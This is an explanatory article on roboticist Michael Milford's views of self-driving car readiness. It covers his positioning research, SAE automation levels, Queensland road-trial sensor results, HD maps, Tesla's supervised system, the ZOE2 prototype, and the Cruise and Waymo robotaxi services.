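# Michael Milford on how far self-driving cars have come

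## Who Michael Milford is and what the levels of automation mean

Michael Milford is a roboticist who studies how machines work out where they are. He is a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia, and joint director of its Centre for Robotics, according to Della Bosca's *Excited, Terrified* (2026). For years he has also used articles, interviews and talks to tell the Australian public how close driverless cars are. In *Michael Milford*, an interview with the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, he said he does this so that people know what is coming and can "see through some of the hype".

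Whether driverless cars are close depends largely on what the speaker means by "driverless". People use the word both for cars that steer themselves while the owner watches the road, which are already on sale, and for cars that could replace a human driver everywhere, which are much harder to build.

### Research on positioning

Milford began a PhD at the University of Queensland in 2003, supervised by the roboticist Gordon Wyeth. They modelled how rats' brains keep track of place and used the model to steer robots. The method is called RatSLAM. SLAM stands for "simultaneous localisation and mapping", the problem of building a map while finding your own position on it. In 2008 Milford and Wyeth mapped a suburb with a single camera and no lasers. Milford told iMOVE that it took about a decade to get from the first theories to technology trials at mine sites.

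SeqSLAM, which Milford and Wyeth published in 2012, is the work that bears most directly on cars. Suppose a car drives a road on a sunny afternoon and stores what its camera sees, then returns on a wet winter night. The new images look so different that a search for the single best match will often pick the wrong place. SeqSLAM instead compares a run of recent images with the stored ones and records the differences in a grid. It then sharpens the grid's contrast, so that a stored image counts as a good match if it resembles the new one more than its neighbours along the route do, even if the resemblance is poor. Finally, as *CNN Feature boosted SeqSLAM for Real-Time Loop Closure Detection* (2017) describes, it searches the grid for the sequence of frames with the lowest total difference. A single dark image could match many streets, but fifty in a row are unlikely to each fit the next few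 metres of the daytime route by chance.

The paper won the award for best robot vision paper at that year's main robotics conference. Talbot, Garg and Milford (2018), in *OpenSeqSLAM2.0*, point to a large body of work that built on it. In one follow-up, *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras*, the method recognised places recorded in daylight from badly blurred pictures taken with cheap cameras at night, in almost complete darkness.

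SeqSLAM assumes that the two journeys line up well, and the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) warns of poor results when the frame rates differ. SeqSLAM also needs a reasonably long sequence. Chancán (2020), in *DeepSeqSLAM*, matched summer to winter images along a 728 km route using only two frames at a time. SeqSLAM scored 2% on a standard measure of matching accuracy, against 72% for a newer method that learns from data. Using only two frames put SeqSLAM at a severe disadvantage, but the result shows how much the method depends on sequence length.

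These experiments measure whether a computer can tell where a camera is along a known route, which is a separate problem from spotting a child at the kerb or deciding to brake. Milford can draw on his own published results when he talks about positioning, but his views on whether whole driving systems are ready are those of a well-informed researcher in a neighbouring field.

### Ford, Caterpillar and the Queensland government

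Several of the organisations Milford works with have a stake in how far self-driving cars have come, most clearly Ford. QUT announced a two-year, US$200,000 project with the carmaker, led by Milford, on how to better interpret a car's surroundings using cameras and lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light). According to QUT's project page, *Contextually Informed Joint Perception and Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, the commercial reason is that lidar is expensive and cars already carry cameras. The page also lists a patent document on vehicle localisation that names Milford as an inventor.

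The project team argued that camera positioning had limited use in autonomous vehicles because it performed too poorly in its worst locations, even though its typical scores were good. A car that knows its position on most of a route can still be lost at one junction. QUT (2022) reported that the team's remedy was to have the car learn from experience which of its cameras to trust at each location. On Ford's test data, this reduced the share of the route with poor positioning. Milford made the same point to iMOVE about driving as a whole, saying that refining conventional methods might not reach "a 99.999% reliability level".

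QUT lists the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads and iMOVE among Milford's key collaborators. Milford worked on a project for iMOVE about how automated vehicles will interact with road infrastructure. The project included a 1,200 km road trip through Queensland. Milford has also developed positioning technology with Caterpillar, the machinery maker, for mining.

QUT's staff page, *Professor Michael Milford*, lists only projects with competitive government funding, citing confidentiality agreements for leaving out the rest. It puts the total for projects that Milford has led or co-led at more than $48 million, so the Ford money is small by comparison. A researcher paid to improve positioning has some reason to stress that it still needs work, while a carmaker's partner has some reason to sound hopeful about cars. Both interests are worth knowing about, though neither seems a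 good reason to dismiss what Milford says.

### The six levels

The usual terms for levels of driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how the human and the system divide the work of steering and controlling speed, watching the road, and taking over when something goes wrong.

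| Level | SAE's name | What is left to the human | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | All of the driving | Ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed whatever the car in front does |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steering or speed, and watching the road | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watching the road and correcting the system at once | Freeway assistance that handles steering and speed together |
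| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Taking over when the system asks | A feature that drives in freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, while the system is on and within its limits | Valet parking that sends the empty car to a space |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing | A car that completes any trip, whatever the road, traffic or weather |

At Level 2 the human is still the driver, and it is negligent to stop paying attention. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, but someone has to be ready to respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system must handle problems without human help. If it works only on freeways and the freeway ends while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, it must bring the car to a safe stop. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes cars you might have to drive to maintain safety from those you might have to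 drive only to reach your destination.

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 each have an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed them. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather is a greater technical achievement. You therefore learn little from the label "Level 4" unless you also know where and when the system can drive. Level 5 has no such domain, but the system only has to manage conditions that a typically skilled human driver could, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road.

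The level also describes what the manufacturer intends the car to do. The manufacturer assigns it, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel and corrects it. This is reasonable for engineers who need to label a design, but it lets a company truthfully announce a Level 4 car long before anyone has shown that the car can operate without the test driver.

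A Level 4 car can receive remote help and still be Level 4, as long as the system keeps doing the driving. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, a remote worker might look through the cameras and identify it as an empty bag. If the car depends on a remote person to take over when the system fails, it is Level 3. SAE International applies a level to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car as a whole, so one car might offer Level 1 on a country road and Level 4 in a car park.

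### What "self-driving" can mean

SAE International advises against the term "self-driving". It found that people use the term for cars with no driver present, cars in which no human is doing the driving, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving. The last meaning would include adaptive cruise control. "Autonomous" is also ambiguous, because some writers use it only for Level 5 and others for every level.

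A headline about "self-driving cars" could refer to any of three levels of automation. Zheng (2026), in *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, reported on daily use of a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving on Queensland roads. Tesla's full name for the product in Australia is "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and Haghani, in *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*, objects that the name blurs the line between human and machine control. This is a supervised system (Level 2), so a human must watch and be ready to take over at once. A driverless service (Level 4), such as a taxi with nobody at the wheel, runs only in places and conditions that its operator has approved. Full automation (Level 5) would have no such limits.

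Milford sometimes specifies which levels he means. In AIhub's *Interview with Michael Milford* (2021), he said there was no guarantee that "highly autonomous (level 4+) vehicles" would soon become widespread. That phrase includes driverless services and full automation but excludes supervised systems. Elsewhere he gives no number, but the context usually makes his meaning clear. His articles discuss taxis without drivers and cars that people summon on demand, which only makes sense at Level 4 or above. It is fair to read his "driverless" and "autonomous" as meaning Level 4 or above unless he indicates otherwise. On that reading, an improvement in Tesla's supervised product is not direct evidence for or against his claims.

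Milford's doubt in the AIhub interview depends as much on the word "widespread" as on the level. A fleet of driverless taxis in a few cities meets the definition of Level 4 but does not prove him wrong. This makes his doubt hard to refute, but it is also probably closer to what most people want to know, which is whether such cars will reach their own street.

### Articles, interviews and an illustrated book

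Most of Milford's commentary is short and written for a general audience. *Driverless cars could create new jobs in a welcome boost to Australia's motor industry* (Milford, 2018) sets out his early view of the industry. The article, dated 7 February 2018, first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Australian car manufacturing had recently collapsed, and Milford asks whether driverless cars might bring back some skilled work.

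Much of the text is an interview with Brett Dale, then chief executive of the Motor Trades Association of Queensland, and the two men differ in tone. Dale calls the change one of the fastest and most consequential disruptions in transport history. He repeats a prediction that fleets of on-demand autonomous electric cars will cover 95% of US car miles by 2030. He expects mechanics to need new skills, and thinks the trade may need a workforce closer to software engineering. Milford opens by denying that "we're anywhere near a deployable reality" and notes that companies have moderated their timelines. He then suggests that companies could start in city centres, where there is demand at all hours, low speeds make driving less dangerous, and revenue could pay for extra sensors along the streets. In SAE terms, this is a driverless service with a small operating domain.

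The boldest forecasts under Milford's byline are Dale's, so anyone who quotes the article should check which of the two is speaking. Milford and Dale may also be connected. The Org's online profile, *Michael Milford*, lists Milford as a non-executive director of Dale's association from July 2018, five months after the article. QUT's staff page does not mention the post.

The Sydney radio station 2SER interviewed Milford on the same subject in *Will Driverless Cars Transform The Australian Automotive Industry?*, and its page links to a Conversation article by Milford, almost certainly this one. Milford and the roboticist Jonathan Roberts had earlier written about the consequences of driverless cars, in an article that the broadcaster SBS republished as *The winners and losers in the race for driverless cars*. They write that if companies solve the technical problems, millions of transport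 jobs are at risk, cities may need far fewer cars, and passengers may have to pay extra to avoid advertisements. They set no date and do not argue that companies will solve the problems.

Milford's interviews with AIhub and iMOVE are the most useful for his technical views, because the questions are open and his answers are longer than a line. He has also been a guest on podcasts, including the law firm MinterEllison's *Driverless vehicles*, and regularly gives public talks on autonomous vehicles.

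In September 2021 Milford launched an illustrated book, *The Complete Guide to Autonomous Vehicles for Kids and Everyone Else*, on Kickstarter, priced to cover only direct production costs (QUT, 2021). He designed it for older children, but also for parents and grandparents, and wanted future generations to be "well informed about the pros and cons" of such technologies. It covers the origins of autonomous cars, their cameras and radar, lane keeping, artificial intelligence, testing on public roads, and positioning. At the launch Milford named several hurdles: better awareness of vulnerable road users, cyber security, and the effects on urban planning and the car industry. Only the first two are obstacles to building a safe car, since the effects on planning and industry would arise only if the cars worked. He also said his own young children might grow up never needing to drive.

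## Driving in all conditions: what road tests in Queensland found

In February 2019 Milford announced a road trip to test how self-driving technology coped with Australian roads, according to QUT's *Queensland road trip set to test Artificial Intelligence on real Aussie roads* (2019). He said the big problem with autonomous vehicles was that they "don't drive as well as humans in all possible conditions". He said that in some conditions Australian drivers deal with daily, systems at the time either would not switch on or handed control back to the human.

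This claim is about reliability across conditions, which is different from average skill. A car could have fewer crashes per kilometre than human drivers because it does most of its driving on dry freeways, where it is excellent, and still be unable to handle a wet country road at night. Human drivers are often tired or distracted, but they can drive on almost any ordinary road.

Small failure rates also add up over a trip. Suppose a car meets 100 situations on each trip, such as junctions, merges and changes of speed limit, and handles each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only 37% of trips without an error. At 99.9% per situation the figure is 90%, and at the 99.999% that Milford mentioned to iMOVE it is 99.9%. In a 2017 interview with the events company RE-WORK, Milford said it was relatively easy to get a system to 90% or 99% reliability, but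 the last 1% was proving "pathologically difficult".

A company can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping its cars off the road in bad conditions. In *Robotics, AI and Autonomy*, the slides for a talk to an army audience, Milford noted that you can already make an entirely safe autonomous vehicle that is entirely unusable. A driverless service gives up some usability for safety by limiting where and when it runs.

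### The 1,200 km road trip

The study behind the announcement ran from August 2018 to January 2020. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads led the project and Milford led the research. The test car, a Renault Zoe that the team named ZOE1, could not drive itself. A person drove it for about 1,200 km in and around Brisbane over three months of 2019, by day and night and in wet and dry weather. The routes ranged from urban motorways to quiet rural roads, according to the trial record, Austroads' *How Automated Vehicles will Interact with Road Infrastructure*. (Austroads is the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies.)

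ZOE1 carried three forward-facing cameras, a 360-degree camera, a roof-mounted lidar and satellite positioning accurate to within a few centimetres. According to Roads Online's *Robot road-trip*, the team collected data with these sensors and processed it later on powerful computers. The software had to find and classify road signs, find traffic lights, trace lane markings and work out the car's position. The team started with open-source programs and modified them or trained them further on Australian data, because some Australian signs, markings and lights look different from those elsewhere.

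Results were worst for signs. The table shows the figures for camera-only software from iMOVE's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020), a summary of the project's full report. Both columns are percentages of the number of real signs, so false detections can exceed 100%.

| Where or when | Correct detections | False or wrongly classified detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorways | 20% | 165% |
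| Rural roads | 35% | 175% |
| Arterial roads | 45% | 120% |
| Collector roads (which link local streets to arterials) | 40% | 120% |
| All roads by day | 40% | 120% |
| All roads at night | 20% | 180% |

The false detections are arguably worse than the 40% detection rate that people usually quote. For every 100 real signs in daylight, the software reported about 40 correctly and made another 120 false reports. Three in four of its reports were wrong in daylight, and nine in ten were wrong at night. A car that acted on these reports would keep changing speed for signs that did not exist.

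For every 100 real traffic lights on arterial roads, the software found about 68 and made 85 false detections. Railway signals, light displays at service stations and water on the lens all caused errors. The team did not test whether the software could tell if a light was red, yellow or green, which is what a driver most needs to know.

The software did better with lane markings, tracing them correctly 85% of the time on highways and 70% on other roads. The team left out bends sharper than 30 degrees, which made up only 5% of the route. The software could fill in short gaps in a worn line, but it struggled at intersections, on cracked or wet surfaces, and where old markings still showed through. It was more accurate at night (85%) than by day (75%), perhaps because headlights make reflective paint stand out.

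To locate the car, the team matched camera images against images recorded earlier, as in Milford's own research. This placed the car within 10 metres of its true position 95% of the time by day and 55% at night. Lidar placed it within one metre 72% to 80% of the time, and darkness made little difference. Accuracy of 10 metres is enough to identify the street but not the lane, and the project had set out to study positioning to within a few centimetres.

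Training on Australian data improved detection, but only to a level "insufficient for safe autonomous operation of a vehicle", according to the report quoted in iMOVE's *Autonomous vehicles and Australian roads*.

### What the road trip could not show

The finding applies to the software that Milford's team tested, so the 40% does not show what self-driving cars in general could see in 2019, let alone in 2026. The report attributes most of the failures to the team's own approach, above all to how little training and development the algorithms had received. iMOVE cites a comparison that suggests how much this matters. In a 2019 Austroads study of highways and motorways, one method of processing recorded video identified only 49% of speed signs. A commercial product from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras to carmakers, identified 99% of the speed signs that human surveyors had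 found, though on a smaller sample of roads.

Because a human drove ZOE1, the software's mistakes did not affect the car. The study could not show whether missing a sign would have led to a dangerous speed or whether the car would have just followed the traffic. It also could not show whether a system that saw everything would have braked in time, or how other drivers would have reacted to it. Before the trip, Milford told QUT that safety was an "off-shoot" and not the focus of the study.

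The study is also weak evidence for Milford's comparison with humans, because its figures measure the software against the signs on the road, and human drivers miss signs too. It does support the part of his claim about conditions. The same software on the same car did twice as well at finding signs by day as at night, and twice as well on collector roads as on motorways. An average over the whole trip would have hidden these differences.

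### Cameras, radar and lidar

Some of this variation comes from the sensors themselves. Milford goes through the main ones in his talk slides, which give these strengths and weaknesses:

| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Richest source of information; high resolution; relatively cheap | Poor at measuring distance; darkness and bad weather degrade the image |
| Radar | Works through fog, smoke and some rain; useful for avoiding collisions | Coarse, with no fine detail; moderate to high price |
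| Lidar | Measures distances accurately in every direction; good for detecting vehicles and pedestrians, and for mapping and positioning | Only medium resolution; heavy rain and airborne particles disrupt it; expensive |
| GPS | Good for planning a journey | Unreliable in tunnels and among tall buildings |

The slides date from around 2020, so the prices may have changed since, but the sensors' physical limits are more lasting. A lidar supplies its own light, which explains why ZOE1's lidar positioning held up at night when its camera positioning did not. Carmakers often combine sensors to make up for each other's weaknesses, but this only works if a second sensor can pick up the missing information. Reading the printed number on a speed sign depends mainly on cameras, and iMOVE reports that lidar would have improved only a fraction of the sign detections.

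Better sensors also do not detect what other people are about to do. Milford says in his slides that recognition is often not enough, and that systems working around people also need to understand intent and context and predict what happens next. The road trip did not test these abilities, or how a car handles unpredictable pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, which Milford calls arguably the hardest challenge of all.

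### How an HD map makes up for a missed sign

The biggest improvement in the study came from an HD map, which records lanes, signs and traffic lights precisely enough for a car to use while driving. QUT reported that the software correctly identified about 40% of signs with cameras alone and more than 97% when it also had a map. With a map, it correctly identified about 98% of traffic lights. Milford called such maps the most critical factor in making cameras more effective.

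Suppose a truck hides a 60 km/h sign from the camera. With an HD map, the car can still get the speed limit right:

1. Before the trip, someone has surveyed the road and stored the sign's position and meaning in the map.
2. During the trip, the car works out its own position on the map.
3. The software looks up which signs should be coming into view and where.
4. It compares this with the camera image. If the camera picks up the sign, the map confirms it. If the truck is in the way, the software takes the limit from the map.

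The map also helps the software identify false detections. If the camera detects a speed sign where the map has none, the detection may be wrong. iMOVE's *HD mapping Australia’s CAV future*, which introduces a later review that Milford led, describes using maps both to check sensor data and to fill gaps when rain or an obstruction limits the sensors' view.

The jump from 40% to 97% needs careful interpretation because the team tested the map on only 255 signs, compared with 29,940 for the daytime result without a map. The map also already contained the signs, so a high score is expected as long as the map is correct and the car has the right position on it. The result shows that a good map makes the camera's task much easier, but not that anyone can keep such a map correct for all of Queensland.

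### Why maps go out of date

In April 2021 Milford told QUT (2021) that map updating was "a major challenge to autonomous vehicle adoption everywhere". He said current maps lacked some necessary information and had no links to information about changes to the road. European mapping products also needed customising because they did not recognise some Australian signs.

An outdated map can mislead a car at roadworks. The map might show an 80 km/h limit and two straight lanes when a crew has just put up a temporary 40 km/h sign and moved traffic to the other side of the road. The camera may read the new sign correctly, but the map has no sign there, so the check that normally removes false detections may reject a real one. The stored lane lines run straight into the work site. The crew may also have moved objects that the car uses to find its position. ZOE1's lidar positioning had trouble when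 near-permanent objects such as scaffolding disappeared.

A car can respond by relying on its cameras over the map, but cameras tend to be weak at reading temporary and changing signs. The road operator Transurban drove seven commercially available cars along 5,500 km of motorway in south-east Queensland. iMOVE reports that the cars' digital maps were sometimes wrong, and that electronic speed signs were misread or unreadable 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels.

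Positioning errors can make even a current map misleading. Milford told QUT that there would be "nothing worse" than a car using the wrong section of the map because it had mistaken its location, and he named heavy rain and tunnels as places where positioning was arguably not yet reliable enough. His slides compare two positioning systems. The first works 99.9% of the time but gives no warning when it fails, so the car acts on a wrong position 0.1% of the time. The second works 99% of the time but detects 99% of its own failures, so the car acts on a wrong position 0.01% of the time. The second system is ten times safer in this respect, but the car needs something safe to do during the roughly 1% of the time when the system detects a failure. Milford adds that such a system is hard to build.

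To fix outdated maps, Milford proposed that governments, map companies and possibly the cars themselves share information about changes to the road. He thought a staged effort could produce a working prototype within two years. QUT had an interest in this, since it was already working with government and industry on HD maps, and the review Milford led suggested further trials with the university's own research cars.

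Not every company accepted that cars need these maps. Milford said in the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *High definition map collaboration essential to automated vehicle success* (2021) that most automated vehicles required them to operate safely. According to the road trip summary, almost all major manufacturers used lidar and some form of HD map, and only one used neither. The summary does not name that manufacturer, but the description fits Tesla. The study concluded that positioning was unlikely to be good enough for autonomous driving without lidar or HD maps. Tesla has since put its system on Queensland roads, so there is now some evidence of how a car of this kind performs there.

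### Edge cases and the University of Queensland trial

An edge case is a rare situation that a driving system was not prepared for, such as a sofa in a traffic lane. Milford usually calls it a "corner case". In the RE-WORK interview, he said these cases are hard to study because you cannot keep exposing a real car to events like a pedestrian jumping out in front of it. If edge cases are the main obstacle, a system should handle ordinary driving well and fail mostly in unusual situations.

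Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, got different results from daily driving in the supervised Tesla. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues recorded more than 500 safety-critical events in just over 100 days. In each event, the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road. The team never completed a trip without an intervention. Most of the events were everyday situations.

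The driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time in school zones with time-restricted speed limits. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small local bridge. It also had trouble with complex roundabouts, merging lanes, steep streets full of parked cars, and weather that obscured the road markings. Once, Zheng had to brake hard because the car might otherwise have stopped on a railway line behind another vehicle.

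Zheng was also impressed by much of the driving. The trial's public log, White Box Autonomy's *First-hand Reports*, marks 25 of its first 60 entries as "impressive", including one in which the car stopped for a puppy and another in which it kept its distance from an unsteady pedestrian after dark. The project's ultimate goal, according to White Box Autonomy's *About*, is to document safety-critical events, especially rare ones that may not come up in testing, so it did not set out to collect everyday failures.

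The trial is clearly limited as a measurement because it used one car, mostly around Brisbane, and the researchers decided what counted as an event. Zheng gives no total distance, so readers can't calculate a rate to compare with other systems. Still, a test in Belgium found some similar problems. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that a Belgian road safety group saw the system speed in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, covers what may be the same test and also reports that the system misidentified road signs.

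Tesla's own figures look much better. According to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company counted one collision per 1.78 million km with the system on in Australia and New Zealand, against one per 1.07 million km for manually driven Teslas. That is 40% fewer collisions per kilometre. Both sets of results could easily be true, because at that rate a single car would most likely go 100 days without a collision however often its driver stepped in. Tesla's figures measure a car and an attentive human together, and may also reflect where people choose to switch the system on. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends judging supervised systems by interventions and near misses as well as collisions, which seems right if the aim is to learn how well the car would drive alone.

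The trial partly supports Milford's emphasis on signs and markings. On a rough count, 11 of the 35 log entries not marked "impressive" involve speed limits or road markings, and another six involve late or wrong lane choices. But in several cases the car had the right information and still did the wrong thing. It detected one school zone but kept accelerating while its warning chime sounded. On a highway, it displayed the correct limit of 80 km/h but drove at about 60. A study like the road trip, which only checked what the software detected, would have counted both as successes.

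The trial suggests that edge cases are not yet the main problem for this system. Rare events become the chief obstacle only once a car can handle common ones, and this car still needed help on every trip. On these roads, it had more left to solve than Milford's last 1%, which remains as hard as before. It is also unclear what counts as rare. A school zone is routine for a Brisbane driver, but its exact combination of signs and hours may be unusual in data collected mostly in other countries.

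Zheng wants governments and carmakers to start by fixing these repeatable problems with clearer markings, more consistent signs and less ambiguous intersections. The road trip study gave similar advice for cars without lidar or HD maps, and Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* (2023) also covers markings, signs and signals. The Queensland transport department sponsors Zheng's university post and led the road trip project, which may partly explain why both pay so much attention to the road. New paint or a map entry could plausibly fix the car's failure at the small bridge, which happens in the same place each time. Neither would help much when two cars reach a merge together and one has to give way.

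## From demonstrations to cars with no driver

Evidence about self-driving cars comes from filmed demonstrations, supervised systems in daily use, and driverless services. A filmed demonstration proves that a car completed one route at least once. Daily use of a supervised system shows how safely a car and an attentive human drive together, and the number of interventions shows how much the human contributes. Only a driverless service proves that a car can drive with nobody at the wheel, and only in the places and conditions where the service operates.

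### ZOE2, the Queensland research car

ZOE2 could drive itself, unlike its predecessor ZOE1, the car from the 2019 road trip. To build it, engineers in France fitted a stripped-back electric Renault with lidar, cameras and other sensors, according to Cranenburgh's *Australian research is driving us closer to the cars of the future* (2021). In August 2019 the car drove Queensland's transport minister about six kilometres through live traffic south of Brisbane, at up to 50 km/h. Members of the public later rode in it at Bundamba and Bundaberg, according to iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety Study*.

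The car then went to Mount Isa, a mining city in the state's north-west. Up to 100 residents could book a ride to see it handle traffic lights, merge and avoid obstacles. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Mt Isa to experience the future of transport with ZOE2* (2023) dates these tests to 10–14 July 2023, though some accounts place them in 2024.

ZOE2 is a Level 4 prototype, so it must respond safely when it can't continue. If it needs a human and none is available, it pulls over on the left, parks and turns on its hazard lights. In another mode, which the team calls "horse", it asks the person on board to confirm its actions on a screen when visibility is limited. The researchers can also stop it by remote control, and the automation won't switch on without a radio link to the remote.

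The public rides were good at changing opinions. iMOVE Australia's *Safely deploying automated vehicles on Australian roads* reports that 98.3% of participants in the on-road demonstrations said they would recommend one to others. But a passenger on a 12-minute ride can't tell a car that fails once in 50 trips from one that fails once in 50,000. Longer testing revealed problems that a short ride could easily miss. Some sensors sat too low for Brisbane's hills, and the car had trouble detecting overhanging loads, such as a ladder on the back of a ute.

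### Tesla's Melbourne video

In May 2025 Tesla released a video of a Model 3 crossing central Melbourne under its supervised system, which Australian customers could not yet use. The Driven's *Tesla self-driving FSD software used in Australia for first time* says that a driver enters the destination and the car drives from one end of the city centre to the Crown complex without intervention. The car lets pedestrians cross on Little Bourke Street, a narrow street full of restaurants, and makes a hook turn, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane to keep the intersection clear for trams.

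The video shows that the software could handle a manoeuvre that many human drivers find difficult. It doesn't show how often the software could do so, because Tesla chose which trip to publish. A car that needed help on half its trips would still have an 88% chance of completing at least one of three trips without help.

On 9 September 2025, Australia's ABC News reported that the test had no state approval. Mulach writes in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving comes under fire in Australia* that the Victorian government told the ABC's 7.30 program it had not approved any testing of "fully autonomous vehicles" in the city centre. Tesla reportedly had not applied for the permit Victoria requires for automated vehicle trials. Queensland, where Tesla had demonstrated the system to journalists, said Tesla did not need a permit there but drivers had to keep at least one hand on the wheel.

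The government's statement leaves open whether Tesla broke the rules, since Tesla does not call the car fully autonomous and classifies the system as Level 2. In *Tesla rolls out Full Self-Driving in Australia*, Gardner (2025) argues that Level 3 fits better because the car can complete a door-to-door journey without the driver touching the wheel or pedals. Under SAE International's definitions, the system is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road.

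Tesla released the system to Australian customers on 18 September, nine days after the ABC report, according to GoAuto's *Tesla introduces FSD in Australia... sort of* (2025).

### Could the driver have intervened in time?

Milford told the ABC that a driver could hardly have intervened in time if the car had gone wrong near pedestrians. Amit Trivedi, who leads the ZOE2 project for the state transport department, puts human reaction time at 1.3 to 1.4 seconds in Drive's *The first places you’re likely to see self-driving cars in Australia* (2025). At 30 km/h, a car travels about 11 metres in that time.

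People who drive manually have the same reflexes, but they know when they intend to brake. A supervisor first has to notice that the car has not braked when it should have. Here is an illustration, which is not Milford's:

1. A car approaches a pedestrian at 30 km/h. To stop gently, it should start braking about 11.6 metres away.
2. It fails to brake. The supervisor notices at that point and takes 1.3 seconds to react, during which the car travels 10.8 metres.
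3. Less than a metre remains, but even an emergency stop needs more than four metres on a dry road. The car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

A test driver with a foot over the brake might react in 0.7 seconds instead, and the car would then stop more than a metre short. So Milford's claim is plausible for an ordinary driver but depends on how alert the person is and how suddenly the car goes wrong. If the car swerved towards someone two metres away, no human would be fast enough. A supervisor can do more about a danger that develops slowly, as at the railway crossing where Zheng braked.

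The ZOE2 team measured a related delay on a test track. Volunteers sat in the driver's seat for about 30 minutes while the car alternated between automated and manual driving. *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study* (Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues, 2023) reports on these transitions. iMOVE Australia's summary recommends allowing at least five to six seconds for a safe takeover. Steering was less stable in the first five seconds. A British report, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* (2025), cites studies with response times of 3 to 20 seconds.

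These figures apply when a car asks a human to take over, so they probably overstate the delay for someone already watching the road. But that person may get no request and have to notice the car's mistake on their own.

Tesla tells owners in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that they are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, and that the features do not make the car autonomous. In the owner's manual, Tesla asks for particular care at blind corners, at intersections and in narrow driving situations. A cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

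Tesla and Milford could both be right, because Tesla is describing who is responsible and Milford is describing what a person can physically do. A driver can be legally responsible for a collision they had no time to prevent. The practical remedy is to brake whenever in doubt, but a driver who does this near every pedestrian is doing much of the driving themselves.

### How much do 100 clean trips prove?

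Suppose a car completes 100 trips and nobody has to intervene. This example is also an illustration and not Milford's. If the chance of failure on each trip is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. For someone who drives to work and back each day, that would mean a failure roughly every 17 working days.

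Deaths are much rarer than interventions, so ruling out a high death rate takes far more driving. Human drivers in the US had roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the mid-2010s. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. One car driving 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years.

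The calculation assumes that trips are independent and that the failure rate is constant, but neither is quite true of self-driving cars. Cars in a fleet share software, so several can make the same mistake in the same place, and a software update or a move to new roads can suddenly change the failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the record includes every trip, so it cannot be applied to a selection of promotional videos.

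### What became of Cruise, and Tesla's robotaxis

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once Waymo's main American rival. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

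Pulling over is the standard safe response for a Level 4 car, as it is for ZOE2. In this case it made the injuries worse, because the software had misclassified the collision. A car must correctly identify what has just happened before it can choose a safe way to stop.

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The driver's seat was empty, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so those rides did not prove that the car could operate without supervision. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without the employee on board, which is a much stronger test. The robotaxi service is separate from the supervised system on sale in Australia.

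### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the strongest record of the three. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Sources disagree on how many places it serves. Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* counted 14 cities after Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Reports from November give 13 operating areas or 15 metropolitan areas.

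Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In April 2025, it completed 250,000 a week everywhere it operated, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

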